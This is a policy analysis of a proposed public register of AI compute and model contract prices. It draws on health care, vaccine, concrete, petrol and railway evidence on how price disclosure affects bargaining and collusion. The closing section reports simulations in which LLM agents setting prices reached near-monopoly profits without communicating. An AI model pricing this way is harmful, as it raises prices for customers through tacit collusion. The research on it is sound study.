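The second step depends on both sides using the same identifiers. According to Legal 500's *FTC Warning Letters And Final Transparency In Coverage Rules Mark Latest Steps* (2026), officials found three main failings in the original insurer rules, one of which was that hospital and insurer files did not match up well. Researchers have still combined them, as *Price Transparency Compliance Among Hospitals Caring for Disadvantaged Populations* did for ten cancer operations. CMS began requiring hospitals to include standard identifiers in 2026 and, according to GAO, is also testing automated checks for incomplete and inaccurate data.

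Matching won't catch two companies that agree to file the same false figure, but auditing a random sample can. If a seller and its customers have falsified 12 of 250 records, a random sample of 50 has a 94% chance of including at least one of them. The largest compute contracts are so few that auditors could examine them all.

CMS chose hospitals to review mainly from public complaints. As a result, large hospitals, which make up 14% of hospitals, received 31% of its enforcement actions. Complaints would work even less well for private AI contracts, because outsiders can't complain about an undisclosed contract if they don't know it exists.

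### Penalties and corrections

Hospital fines were at first at most $300 a day, an amount one health-data executive considered financially negligible. In 2022 CMS raised the maximum to $5,500 a day for the largest hospitals, or about $2 million a year. CMS reviewed 1,746 hospitals from 2021 to 2023 and took action against 1,287, usually starting with a warning and 90 days to fix the problems. It fined 14, none of them for inaccurate data. By September 2026 the total had reached 28.

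A $2 million fine would be trivial compared with Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon. McKernon and colleagues propose fining developers a percentage of their yearly turnover instead. One per cent of Anthropic's revenue for just the first half of 2026 would be $163 million. McKernon and colleagues would also require customers to check that a model is registered before using it. Hadfield and colleagues would make it illegal to use an unregistered model.

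That would be excessive for a missing price report, but a milder version could work well. Courts could refuse to enforce a minimum-spend clause until the seller had reported the contract. A cloud company counting on ten years of guaranteed payments would then have a strong reason to report on time.

A company that corrects its own honest mistake within a set period should not be fined, but the register should keep the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change. Otherwise a seller could quietly rewrite a price after a customer complained. Officials proposed a similar change log for health insurers' files, but Mondaq's list of the new files in the final rules does not include it. Companies should also have to correct the errors the register flags, which the federal sales database does not require.

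### How companies could hide a discount

A cloud company that wants to hide a 20% discount on a favoured developer's $10 million contract can charge the full price and give the developer $2 million in credits. A register that recorded only the contract price would show no discount. Most other ways of hiding the real price also move value to somewhere nobody checks.

| Method | Example | Field that would reveal it |
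|---|---|---|
| Credits | Full price, with free compute later | Credits |
| Bundling | Normal price for the model, cheap data storage | Other products in the deal |
| Equity | Seller overpays for the buyer's shares | Investment links |
| Late rebate | Seller returns 15% at the end of the year | Amounts billed and paid |
| Revenue share | Low hourly price, but the seller takes part of the buyer's sales | Other payments |
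| Splitting | Three $4 million contracts instead of one for $12 million | Buyer's parent company |
| Middleman | Seller discounts to a reseller, which passes it on | Sales channel |
| Relabelling | Same model under a "custom" name | Service and exact version |
| False starting point | Seller raises the list price just before signing | List price, with its date |
| Better service | Same price, first place in the queue for chips | Service level |
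| Side letter | A second document changes the terms | Amendments |

The reporting threshold has to apply to everything a corporate group buys from a seller, or purchases split into smaller contracts will never reach the register. Bundles need a rule for dividing the price between products. A US Department of Labor rule of October 2026 has one for pharmacy benefit managers, the middlemen that negotiate drug prices for health plans. According to National Law Review's *PBM Transparency Moves Forward*, they must divide bundled fees by service in good faith and disclose what they receive from drug makers. A health plan can choose its own auditor and demand an annual audit, which also covers records held by affiliates and subcontractors.

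A price register needs that last power most. If a cloud company's investment arm buys the shares while its sales arm signs the compute contract, the sales arm's records may contain nothing unusual. Some favours are never recorded, such as an unwritten promise of early access to the next chip. Auditors might detect such a promise after the chips arrive by comparing several customers' delivery dates.

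## What disclosure does to bargaining

Once a register holds accurate prices, a customer who has been overpaying can see it and ask for a better deal. But sellers will know that their other customers can see every discount, which gives them a reason to offer fewer. Disclosure can therefore leave some buyers worse off even if the average price falls.

### How other buyers' prices help

A buyer often overpays because it doesn't know how low the seller would go. Grennan and Swanson (2018), in *Transparency and Negotiated Prices*, explain this with a standard economic model in which buyer and seller take turns making offers and both lose something by waiting. If both sides know everything and the buyer makes the first offer, the price is

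p = c + V × δS(1 − δB) / (1 − δBδS)

Here c is the seller's cost, and V is the gap between that cost and the most the buyer would pay. δB and δS are the fractions of a deal's value that the buyer and the seller keep if agreement takes one more round. A seller that loses little by waiting has a δS close to 1 and gets a higher price.

For example, suppose a medical device costs $1,000 to supply and is worth $2,000 to a hospital whose δB is 0.9. A patient seller, with a δS of 0.9, gets $1,474. A less patient one, with a δS of 0.8, gets $1,286. A hospital that can't tell which seller it faces may assume the patient one and offer $1,474 to a seller that would have accepted $1,286. If it can see that other hospitals paid about $1,286, it knows to hold out for that price.

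### What hospitals saved

Grennan and Swanson tested this with data from PriceGuide, a database run by the non-profit ECRI Institute. Hospitals that subscribe can compare what they pay for supplies with what other hospitals pay. Subscribers submit their purchases every month, and new members also submit a year of earlier purchases. Grennan and Swanson had the purchase orders of about 17% of US hospitals from 2009 to 2014. They compared price changes at each hospital after it first logged in with price changes over the same period at hospitals that joined earlier or later.

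The most detailed results are for coronary stents, small tubes that hold arteries open. The study covered 508 facilities, which paid an average of about $1,615 per stent and bought from only four manufacturers.

| Purchases | Change in price per stent after access |
|---|---|
| All | $3 lower (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Those in the highest fifth of prices | $27 lower |
| Highest fifth of prices, low volume | $17 lower |
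| Highest fifth of prices, high volume | $71 lower |

The hospitals that saved had been paying too much, and they saved most where they bought enough to make negotiating worthwhile. Even a saving of $71 is only about 4% of the average price.

Contracts also delayed the savings. Hospitals renegotiated in only about 9% of the months in which they bought a given stent. When those paying the highest prices renegotiated, access to the database lowered their price by about $76. AI customers who pay as they go could use a register's prices immediately, but Anthropic would gain little from a lower price at another cloud company while it owes Amazon a minimum through 2036.

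Hospitals probably saved money because they could see what others paid, as prices for new stents help to show. Hospitals usually negotiate their first price for a new stent within a month or two of its launch, before the database has useful figures for it. Database members got no clear advantage on those first prices, but the members paying the most saved about $30 once they could see other hospitals' prices. There is weaker support for the other explanation, that hospital managers used the database to push their own negotiators harder.

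Grennan and Swanson then looked at 52 types of product. Hospitals that had been paying a high price for a large volume of a product saved 3.9% on devices that doctors choose, such as stents and artificial hips, and 1.6% on commodities such as gloves. On a Claude contract of $10 million a year, a 3.9% saving would be $390,000 a year. But hospitals that had been paying the lowest prices for devices that doctors choose paid about 1.4% more after they got access. That increase disappeared in another version of the analysis, so it may not be real.

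The stent study is the best available evidence on how a register would help AI buyers. Like frontier AI, the stent market has few sellers, private contracts and professional negotiators. But AI buyers would find it harder to prove that they were overpaying, because AI contracts can differ in many ways, while a stent is the same in every hospital. The study is much weaker evidence on how sellers would respond. The hospitals chose to subscribe and most US hospitals weren't in the data, so a manufacturer had less reason to worry about who would see a discount than it would under a public register.

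### What happens to the discount

Suppose serving a model costs a developer $2 per million tokens. Buyer A could get an equally good service elsewhere for $4, and buyer B, which has fewer options, for $8. Both buy the same amount. Assume each negotiation splits the gains equally, so the price is halfway between the lowest the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. If prices are secret, A pays $3 and B pays $5, an average of $4.

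Now suppose the seller must give B whatever price it gives A.

1. If the seller makes no deal with A, it sells only to B at $5 and earns $3.
2. If it agrees on a price p with A, it earns p − 2 from each buyer, or 2(p − 2) in total.
3. It will therefore deal with A only if 2(p − 2) is at least $3, which means a price of at least $3.50.
4. A won't pay more than $4, so they settle halfway between $3.50 and $4, at $3.75.

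B saves $1.25, A pays 75 cents more, and the average price falls from $4 to $3.75. (Splitting the dollars gained exactly in half would give $3.67, because each extra dollar from A also brings in one from B. The pattern would be the same.)

The result changes if B buys three times as much as A. Without A, the seller earns $3 on each of B's three units, or $9. With A, it sells four units at a single price p and earns 4(p − 2), so it must charge at least $4.25 to match that $9. A can get the service elsewhere for $4, so there is no deal. The rule was meant to help B, but B still pays $5. The seller loses the $1 it used to earn from A, and only the supplier that A now pays $4 gains.

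In this example, the deal with A falls through once B buys more than twice as much as A. B can also stand for a group of customers, because the seller's decision depends on how much it sells to everyone who could claim A's price.

However, a register would only let B see the seller's lowest price and ask for it; the seller wouldn't have to agree. If B, still buying three times as much, had an even chance of getting A's price, the seller would earn 2.5(p − 2) + 4.5 by selling to A at price p. That equals $9 when p is $3.80, so a deal is possible again, at $3.90.

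| Case | A pays | B pays | Average per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal volumes, secret prices | $3.00 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| Equal volumes, B gets A's price | $3.75 | $3.75 | $3.75 |
| B buys three times as much, secret prices | $3.00 | $5.00 | $4.50 |
| B buys three times as much and must get A's price | $4.00, elsewhere | $5.00 | $4.75 |
| B buys three times as much and has an even chance of A's price | $3.90 | $4.45 on average | $4.31 |

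A pays more in every version of disclosure. B gains in two of the three by forcing the seller to share a discount. B learns nothing from A's price, because everyone in the example already knows the seller's cost. A real buyer might gain both from a shared discount and from learning about the seller's cost.

Cutler and Dafny (2011), in *Designing Transparency Systems for Medical Care Prices*, make the same argument about hospitals. A hospital might charge one insurer less because that insurer would otherwise send patients elsewhere. If the hospital has to publish both prices, a second insurer will demand the lower one, so the hospital becomes less willing to offer it. Cutler and Dafny add that this happens only where one side has market power. When many sellers compete, prices are already close to cost. Frontier AI has few sellers, so the argument applies. Low hospital prices rose after federal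 rules later made hospitals publish their prices, which fits the argument but doesn't prove it.

### Clauses that promise the lowest price

Some contracts contain the rule from the example, known as a most-favoured-customer or most-favoured-nation clause. The seller promises the buyer terms at least as good as any other customer's. Competition Policy International describes a retroactive form, in which the seller refunds the difference if another customer pays less.

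In the 1960s and 1970s, General Electric and Westinghouse each promised turbine buyers that if it sold the same type of turbine for less within six months, it would refund them the difference. A discount for one customer therefore also meant refunds for recent buyers. According to Cutler and Dafny, the US Justice Department alleged that this policy, together with published price books, was a tacit attempt to raise prices, and both companies dropped the policy in a settlement.

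A large buyer can also use such a clause against its competitors. Cutler and Dafny describe a lawsuit in which the Justice Department accused Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, a health insurer, of paying some hospitals more if they agreed to charge its rivals even more. A hyperscaler that resells Claude might want a similar promise from Anthropic so that a smaller cloud company couldn't get a better deal.

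The best evidence on prices comes from Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Under a 1990 law, drug makers had to give Medicaid the lowest price they offered any buyer. Because Medicaid is so large, a discount for a small insurer could become very expensive for the drug maker, as in the example when B is the bigger buyer. The economist Fiona Scott Morton found that the rule raised the price of brand-name drugs that faced generic competition, by about 4% for the median product. She found no significant increase for patented drugs and little change in hospital prices.

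A later reform made it possible to study patented drugs again. Medicaid gets the larger of a minimum rebate and the best discount given to any other buyer. If the minimum is 15%, a drug maker that gives a private insurer 20% off must also give Medicaid 20% off. If the minimum rises to 23%, the insurer's discount no longer costs the drug maker anything extra on Medicaid sales. Congress raised the minimum in 2010, and *Profiting from Most-Favored-Customer Procurement Rules* (Feng, Hwang and Maini, 2023) finds that drug spending outside Medicaid fell by 2.5%. Removing the best-discount rule would have cut that spending by an estimated further 3.5%, though Medicaid itself would probably have paid more.

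Linking one buyer's price to the average that others pay can also raise the others' prices. *The Distortionary Effects of Government Procurement* (Duggan and Scott Morton, 2006) looks at drugs for which Medicaid's payment depended on the average private price. A drug maker that sold mostly to Medicaid could raise its revenue by charging private customers more. When Medicaid's share of a drug's sales was 10 percentage points higher, the drug's average price was 7% to 10% higher. Makers of newer drugs with large Medicaid sales were also more likely to introduce new versions, which let them set a new price.

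Governments may be tempted to use an AI price register to set the prices they pay, for example at 20% below the average price other customers pay for a model. If government sales were a large part of the market, developers would have a reason to raise that average. They could also release new model versions more often, which is far easier than making a new drug. GSA's older contract rules posed a milder version of this risk, because they could tie the government's price to what some commercial customers paid.

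The US government is nevertheless expanding the approach. In January 2026 it launched a voluntary programme under which drug makers give Medicaid extra rebates if its price exceeds what certain other wealthy countries pay. *Most-favored-nation pricing could save Medicaid $8.6B* (Becker's, 2026) reports a modelled saving of about 35% on the drugs studied. The actual saving will depend partly on whether drug makers become less willing to accept low prices abroad.

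The effects in these studies are probably larger than disclosure alone would cause, because a most-favoured-customer clause lowers the other buyer's price automatically. A buyer who sees prices in a public register still has to negotiate a lower one.

### Vaccines and medicines in poorer countries

Manufacturers often sell vaccines to poor countries for much less than rich ones pay. A poor country may be in A's position because it can't afford more than $4, while the rich countries that could demand the same low price buy far more. If visible prices led manufacturers to end these discounts, people there could go without vaccines.

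In 2014 the World Health Organization launched a public database of the prices countries pay for vaccines. Only 26 countries reported prices in the first year, but 151 reported theirs for 2017. *Price transparency is a step towards sustainable access in middle income countries* (Cernuschi, 2020) reports that at least four countries used the data in negotiations. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania used it when they bought rotavirus vaccine together, and paid 17% to 25% less than they had separately. According to slides published by the Graduate Institute (2020), Macedonia used the data when it decided to change its supplier of HPV vaccine, and its price per dose fell by 77%.

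It isn't clear how much of this came from knowing prices. The Baltic countries also combined their orders, which alone can lower prices. Cernuschi found that buying jointly through United Nations agencies was cheaper than buying alone for 27 of 30 vaccines. Macedonia could turn to another manufacturer. Average prices for three expensive newer vaccines stayed roughly stable from 2014 to 2017 in the middle-income countries that bought without help from these agencies or donors.

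Cernuschi, who helped to build the database, saw no obvious sign that it had harmed prices or supply. More recent figures suggest that prices can stay low after they are published. According to WHO's *MI4A Vaccine purchase data*, countries eligible for support from Gavi, an alliance that helps poor countries buy vaccines, paid $2.75 to $3.30 per dose in 2024 for a common pneumonia vaccine bought through UNICEF. High-income countries that bought it themselves paid $17.14 to $56.81. WHO does not name the countries, but a manufacturer's rich customers can still see that poor countries pay far less.

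The same figures show that publishing prices achieves little on its own. Ten years after the database opened, upper-middle-income countries that bought this vaccine themselves paid from $3.81 to $48.60. Differences in brand and packaging may explain some of that range. A UN report found that some middle-income countries were paying as much as richer ones or more. *The World of Immunization*, a 2021 review, partly blames poor purchasing practices and slow regulatory procedures, which a list of prices doesn't fix.

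The evidence on other medicines is similar. Hinsch, Kaddar and Schmitt (2014), in *Enhancing medicine price transparency through price information mechanisms*, reviewed six databases and interviewed the people who ran them. Some Pacific countries negotiated better terms after they saw their neighbours paying less. In a survey of users of another database, almost half of the price comparisons contributed to some saving. Prices of some HIV drugs also fell and converged, mostly where more than three companies made a generic version. But donors were spending heavily on these drugs at the time, so Hinsch and colleagues didn't credit the fall to transparency alone.

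*Evidence on the effectiveness of policies promoting price transparency* (Joosse, Tordrup and colleagues, 2023) found only two rigorous studies. One looked at showing drug costs to hospital doctors and had mixed results. The other covered a South African policy that required manufacturers to sell each medicine to private buyers at a single public price. Prices fell immediately, especially for generics. But the policy also banned discounts and limited yearly price increases, so nobody can say how much publishing the prices contributed.

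The clearest support for the worry about poor countries comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Affordable Prices Without Threatening the Oncological R&D Pipeline*, Franzen, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) had 400 students negotiate the price of an imaginary cancer drug for real money. In each group, one student played the drug company and four played countries, two with large health budgets and two with small ones.

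| Compared with secret prices | Prices visible | Prices and development costs visible |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | No significant change | 26% lower |
| Price for poorer countries | About 16% higher | No significant change |
| Company's willingness to invest in development | About 17% lower | No significant change |

The 16% increase falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the negotiators were students with four minutes to bargain, not health ministries. Still, the increase is what the theory predicts. When the students could also see the company's costs, prices fell sharply for the richer countries and stayed the same for the poorer ones. An AI register that published only prices would resemble the version without costs, which was less successful. Adding costs would be difficult for a developer that pools its compute, as Anthropic does.

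### Universities, start-ups and poorer countries as AI buyers

Disclosure threatens a small buyer if it now pays less than others and they could demand the same price. Most AI start-ups pay list prices, so they aren't at risk in this way. They are usually in B's position, while a large customer with a negotiated discount is in A's.

Suppose A, the large customer, buys three times as much as B, the start-up. Without A, the seller earns $3 from B. If both pay the same price p, the seller earns 4(p − 2), which equals $3 when p is $2.75. The price ends up halfway between $2.75 and $4, at about $3.38. B's price falls from $5 to that amount, and A's rises to it from $3.

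A real start-up would probably gain less. If the large customer got its discount by promising to spend $50 million, the developer can offer the start-up the same terms, knowing that the start-up can't afford them. And if thousands of small customers could claim the discount, they might together buy more than twice as much as the large customer. The developer would then rather lose the large customer than cut everyone's price, and the start-ups would gain nothing.

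Start-ups that receive cloud credits have more to lose, as do universities whose researchers receive them. But their discounts should be relatively safe, because a seller can limit them to a group that other customers can't join. A bank that sees a university's price can't claim to be a university. The near-free OneGov offers to US agencies were public from the beginning, and sellers went ahead with them anyway. (Those were short promotions meant to win customers, so a permanent discount might be harder to sustain.)

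Poorer countries seem to have few special token prices that disclosure could take away. A start-up in Nairobi generally sees the same price on a developer's public page as one in San Francisco. But disclosure could discourage developers from introducing lower prices for poorer countries, since customers elsewhere would see them and object. Developers already have another reason to hesitate, because a customer in a country with lower prices could resell access to the model just by forwarding other people's requests, which is much easier than reselling vaccines.

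The effect of disclosure also depends on the type of model. *On paper; in practice*, a 2025 study of medicine prices in Indonesia, describes an argument that publishing the prices of patented drugs would slow their spread to poorer countries. It considers transparency more promising for off-patent drugs made by several companies. A frontier model resembles a patented drug because only its developer controls it, while an openly released model that many cloud companies can run is more like a generic. Published prices are therefore safest for poor buyers of open models, whose sellers have the least market power, and riskiest for those buying the strongest models.

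### When a price is no help

Knowing that another customer pays less doesn't help a buyer whose supplier has no spare capacity. In the example, the developer would normally accept any price above its cost of $2, but if its chips are fully booked and another customer will pay $5 for the same tokens, it won't accept less than $5 from B. The price then settles halfway between $5 and $8, at $6.50, and B gains nothing by pointing out that A paid $3 last year. Compute buyers who paid extra for long contracts in the spring of 2026 were in a similar position, and would have learned more from a register's delivery dates than from its prices.

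High switching costs also limit how much a buyer can save by learning what others pay. A company that spends $1 million a year on one model may discover that a rival developer would charge it $800,000. If rewriting and testing its software for the new model would cost $500,000, the company would need two and a half years to recover the expense. Its current supplier can work this out and may refuse to lower the price. Grennan and Swanson suspect that doctors' loyalty to particular brands limited hospitals' savings in the same way, since a hospital can't easily threaten to drop a stent that they insist on using.

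Some buyers have no other acceptable supplier. Cernuschi notes that many countries have approved only one tuberculosis vaccine, or none, so they can have trouble getting doses even though the world makes enough. An agency whose security rules allow only one AI model has the same problem until it approves another.

A buyer with only one supplier can still learn from the prices other buyers paid how far that supplier is likely to lower its price, but to use this knowledge it must be able to refuse an offer and wait. A hospital that uses Claude to summarise meetings could go without it for a month while it negotiates, but a coding company whose product stops working without Claude could not.

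## What disclosure does when sellers are few

Amazon could read a public price register as easily as its customers could. If Microsoft offered a large developer cheaper chips, Amazon would find out and could match the offer, so Microsoft would win less business with the discount and might not offer it. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high by watching and matching one another without an agreement. Competition law can rarely stop this because it generally requires proof of an agreement. Nobody appears to have shown that cloud companies or model developers collude tacitly today, but a register could make it easier for them to start.

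### Why secret discounts keep prices down

Sellers as a group earn the most when all of them keep prices high, but each can earn more by quietly undercutting the rest. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, credit the economist George Stigler with explaining in 1964 that collusion tends to break down unless sellers can see what their rivals really charge and notice changes quickly.

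A simple model shows how much the delay matters. Suppose n sellers offer the same service and share a total profit of M each quarter at a high price, so each earns M/n. One of them secretly charges slightly less and takes the whole market. After k quarters the others find out and cut their prices so far that nobody earns anything again. If a dollar of next quarter's profit is worth δ dollars today, each seller does better by keeping the price high when

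(M/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ M(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Take δ = 0.85, which is low because a new chip or model could upend the market at any time.

| Number of sellers | Longest a discount can stay secret without ending the high price |
|---|---|
| 2 | Four quarters |
| 3 | Two quarters |
| 4 to 6 | One quarter |
| 7 or more | The high price fails even if rivals find out after one quarter |

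Three sellers can keep the price high if they discover each other's discounts within six months, but not if it takes them nine. A register that published every contract after three months could therefore raise prices in a market that had been competitive.

The model is exaggerated, because a seller that undercuts its rivals rarely wins every customer, and price wars end. Sellers can also guess at secret discounts when they lose business. The formula shows only when a high price could last, not whether sellers would reach one without talking to each other.

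### Danish concrete

Denmark ran something close to this experiment without intending to. Its concrete companies posted list prices but gave confidential discounts averaging between 25% and 31%. In October 1993 the Danish Competition Council decided to publish the prices contractors actually paid. It hoped that contractors who saw the discounts would shop around and push prices down.

The Council collected invoices from 18 plants in three regions for two standard grades of ready-mixed concrete. For one month in each quarter, it published each plant's list price, average price and the average of its five lowest prices, usually about three months later.

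Average prices for the two grades rose 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose 1.9%. The increase was sharpest around Aarhus, the country's second city, where prices rose 20% to 25% between April and July. The Council had released its first figures on 8 April. Prices at the four plants competing for customers in Aarhus had differed from their average by up to 30%. By the end of the study they were within about 2% to 4% of it, and the biggest discounts had gone.

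Albaek and colleagues looked for other explanations. Danish plants made almost 20% more concrete in 1994 than in 1993, as construction recovered from a recession. But they still made less than in 1991, and far less than they could have. In 1987, when output was more than 50% higher than in 1994, the industry used only about 41% of its capacity. Wages and energy prices barely changed, and cement, the main ingredient, got cheaper.

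The regional pattern also fits their explanation. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the Council covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where many plants probably had no close competitor to watch.

Still, the evidence has a serious gap, because the Council wouldn't share the prices it had collected before 1994 and there were no figures from regions where it didn't publish. Prices could have been unusually low in January 1994, at the end of a slump, and about to recover anyway. A recovery would explain a rise better than it explains why neighbouring plants ended up charging nearly the same. The average price of all Danish concrete didn't rise in step with the two published grades, which suggests publication mattered. It may also mean that some plants moved their discounts to grades the Council didn't cover.

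In December 1996 the Council decided to stop publishing. It had found that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because they had risen.

Contractors buy concrete for a living, and that wasn't enough to keep prices down, so professional buyers may not be enough to keep AI prices down either. The concrete industry's trade association said it received no reports of members' sales prices. Albaek and colleagues suggest that a company giving secret discounts would also lie about them to its trade association. The Council used invoices, so rivals could believe its figures. Auditing an AI register so that buyers could trust it would also let competing sellers trust it.

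### Petrol stations and supermarkets

Other countries have made shops and petrol stations publish their prices, with mixed results. Chile's petrol rule offers better evidence than the Danish concrete case because researchers have prices from before it began and the government introduced it region by region. From March 2012, stations had to update a public website within 15 minutes of changing a price at the pump. Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, compared stations in six large cities from 2010 to 2013 and found that disclosure raised margins by 9% on average. If the margin was a tenth of the pump price, that increase raised the price drivers paid by about 0.9%.

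Luco also had data on where people used a smartphone app to look up prices. Margins rose least, and sometimes fell, in the areas where drivers searched most, which tended to be richer. Where few drivers searched, the website was mainly useful to competing stations.

In Italy, motorway signs showed the fuel prices at nearby stations. Rossi and Chintagunta, whose study Luco summarises, found that stations' margins fell by 20%. Ater and Rigbi found that when Israeli supermarkets had to put their prices online, price differences between shops shrank quickly and prices fell several months later. Germany's public database of fuel prices appears to have lowered them by 1% to 2%. Large German chains were already watching one another closely, so drivers probably learned more from the database than the chains did. In South Korea, two studies of how petrol prices changed as smartphones spread reached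 opposite conclusions.

Petrol stations in Perth, Australia, must tell the government their prices a day in advance. Luco reports that Byrne and de Roos found the stations took twelve years to learn to use this system to coordinate like an effective cartel. Il Sole 24 Ore describes sellers checking the government's website and following a price rise on Thursdays. A study that ended after the first three or four years could have missed this coordination.

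In Melbourne, five chains subscribed to a private service that showed them every station's price every 15 to 30 minutes. The competition authority thought the service helped them collude, and in 2016 it got one of them, Coles, to leave. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that margins then rose by 50%. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that leaving acted as a commitment. Coles could no longer see and answer every price cut, so its rivals could expect it to stay at a higher price, and they raised theirs. Taking information away from one seller can therefore raise prices. This matters for AI because Amazon, Google and Microsoft can already see much of what Anthropic charges, while a smaller cloud company can't.

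Three differences between these markets explain much of the pattern.

Who uses the information seems to matter most. Drivers in Italy saw the signs as they were choosing where to stop, while many Chileans never opened the app. AI buyers who spend millions would certainly look at a price register, but the Danish contractors had the same reason to look.

The number of competing sellers also matters, because sellers can watch a few rivals far more easily than dozens. Usually fewer than five Danish plants could deliver to a given building site, and the largest company had about 70% of the average local market.

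The third difference is whether prices were secret before disclosure. Petrol stations already displayed their prices on large signs, so a website made them easier to check but told sellers little they couldn't have found out. The discounts on Danish concrete were private, so publication gave sellers new information. An AI register would also reveal negotiated prices, which makes the Danish case the closer comparison, even though the petrol studies have better data.

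### Railways, telephones and compulsory tariffs

For most of the century after 1887, US railways had to publish their prices and charge every customer the published rate. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 let them sign confidential contracts instead. Railways filed the contracts with the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator, which released only a summary.

Small grain shippers soon complained that large ones were getting better deals, much as a small AI developer might complain that Anthropic pays less for chips. In 1986 Congress made railways disclose more about grain contracts. *Information Impacts and Determinants of Information Selection* (Ruppel and Fuller, 1992) describes two levels of disclosure. Anyone could see the customer's name, the route, the volume and the length of the contract. Only a shipper that was affected by the contract and ready to accept its published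 terms could petition to see the rate.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Effects of Disclosure Requirements on Railroad Grain Transportation Contracts* (1992), based on interviews with railways and shippers, found that disclosure gave shippers more bargaining power and made rates more equal. Railways responded by offering standard terms to every customer who qualified, and some largely stopped using contracts. The number of grain contracts fell sharply, but the amount of grain moving under contract didn't.

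However, Albaek and colleagues cite statistical studies that found grain rates rose after the rule and attributed the rise to easier coordination between railways. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier account because the market changed at the same time. Railways had spare grain cars for most of the 1980s, which kept rates low, but the surplus disappeared in late 1987 and 1988, while the rule was still new. Fuller, who worked on those studies, and Ruppel acknowledged that stronger exports or higher costs might explain the rise.

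Ruppel and Fuller therefore ran a laboratory experiment in which groups of three buyers and three sellers, all students, bargained by telephone for real money. Prices rose somewhat when everyone saw all the trades from the previous round. When each student could ask for only two facts about earlier trades, prices showed no clear change. With only 12 sessions, a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Ruppel and Fuller also describe an experiment by Hong and Plott on a proposal to make barge companies file price changes at least 15 days in advance. Filing raised prices and reduced the amount traded, compared with private negotiation.

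The Communications Act of 1934 set a stricter rule for long-distance telephone companies, which had to file their rates with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and charge what they had filed. This made sense when AT&T had a monopoly and the main danger was that it would overcharge or favour some customers. Once MCI and Sprint were competing with AT&T, each company could also see from the filings what the others were about to charge.

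In 1996 the FCC ordered long-distance companies that it classified as lacking market power, by then including AT&T, to stop filing tariffs for most domestic services. It reasoned that competition could keep rates reasonable, and that filing discouraged price cuts and could help companies coordinate. Filed tariffs also had the force of law, so a company could sometimes override a customer's contract by filing a new rate. Lawsuits delayed the change until 2001. To keep customers informed, the FCC later required the companies to make their current rates public.

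The Vanderbilt draft law for cloud companies would bring back much of the old system by requiring posted prices and banning most discounts. Rivals would know what Amazon charged and that it couldn't legally give a large customer a secret discount. The law would help a start-up that now pays more than Amazon's favoured partners, but it would remove the discounts that Stigler thought made collusion hard.

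### How the risk differs between compute and models

Economists usually judge the risk of tacit collusion by looking at a market's structure. The table gives the direction in which each condition points.

| Condition | Hyperscalers renting out compute | Developers selling frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sellers | Towards collusion | Towards collusion |
| Product differences | Towards it for standard rentals, against it for large contracts | Against |
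| Entry by new sellers | Weakly against | Against, except for the hardest tasks |
| Scarce capacity | High prices even without collusion | High prices even without collusion |
| Speed of change | Against, especially for large contracts | Against |

The three hyperscalers have most of the cloud market, and they also compete in many other products, which gives them more ways to respond to each other's price cuts. Neoclouds reduce the risk, since they have a larger share of AI computing than of the cloud as a whole. But a neocloud needs chips, power and a great deal of borrowed money, so new ones can't appear every time prices rise. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, don't help much here because companies that run them still have to rent or buy chips.

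An hour on an H100 is a fairly standard product, so sellers can easily compare prices for it, but large contracts are much harder to compare. If Amazon learned that Microsoft had charged a developer $3.33 per GPU-hour, it wouldn't know whether this was a discount without also knowing about the credits, unused hours and share purchases. A register that worked out a reliable net price would let buyers compare these contracts, but unfortunately it would let sellers like Amazon compare them too.

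The largest contracts make collusion harder to sustain because of their size. A cloud company would be strongly tempted to offer a secret discount if that could win it a ten-year contract like Anthropic's with Amazon, and its rivals couldn't win the customer back for years. Collusion is easier to sustain on monthly rentals, because no single rental is worth starting a price war over and sellers can respond to a discount within weeks. New generations of chips also disrupt prices for both kinds of contract, though less often than new models disrupt token prices.

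A cloud company whose chips are fully booked has no reason to cut prices, and it can't threaten a price war against a rival that does. High prices during a shortage are therefore weak evidence of collusion. The risk of collusion grows when the shortage ends, because sellers then have a reason to undercut each other and the spare chips to retaliate. A register that did no harm in the tight market of 2026 could therefore do harm later. The Danish plants had plenty of spare capacity when their prices rose.

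Few developers sell the strongest models, and some of them have ties that weaken competition further. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns shares in it, so if Google took customers from Claude by cutting prices, it would lose some of the value of those shares.

Most other features of the model market make collusion harder. Developers would have trouble settling on a common price when one model costs more per token but uses fewer tokens. A price they settled on in the spring might make little sense after a new release in the autumn. In the earlier formula, rapid change lowers δ because a seller has less reason to protect profits it may soon lose anyway.

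Open-weight models put downward pressure on prices, because many companies can run the same model. Tadigotla (2026), in *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?*, cites evidence of many new entrants and sharp falls in quality-adjusted prices on the OpenRouter marketplace. But a coding company that needs the strongest model can't credibly threaten to switch to a weaker one. Developers that are short of compute also have little reason to cut prices.

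Developers already publish their list prices, so a register would add only the discounts. That limits the extra risk, but developers use discounts to compete for their biggest customers.

The risk looks greatest for short, standard chip rentals from the hyperscalers and lower for model access. This judgement rests on theory and on other industries, since nobody has been able to test it on AI contracts.

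### When AI models set the prices

Sellers increasingly use software to set prices, which lets them notice and respond to a rival's discount faster. Three studies from October 2026 tested how automated sellers behave in simulated markets.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had cheap versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek run four competing companies. Lee told each model to maximise long-run profit and showed it everyone's prices for the last 20 rounds, but the models couldn't communicate. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 rounds each, and measured profits on a scale from the competitive level (0%) to what a monopoly would earn (100%).

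| Who set the prices | Average position between competition and monopoly |
|---|---|
| Four Claude models | 79% |
| Four Gemini models | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek models | 24% |
| Four GPT models | −15% |
| One of each | 2% |

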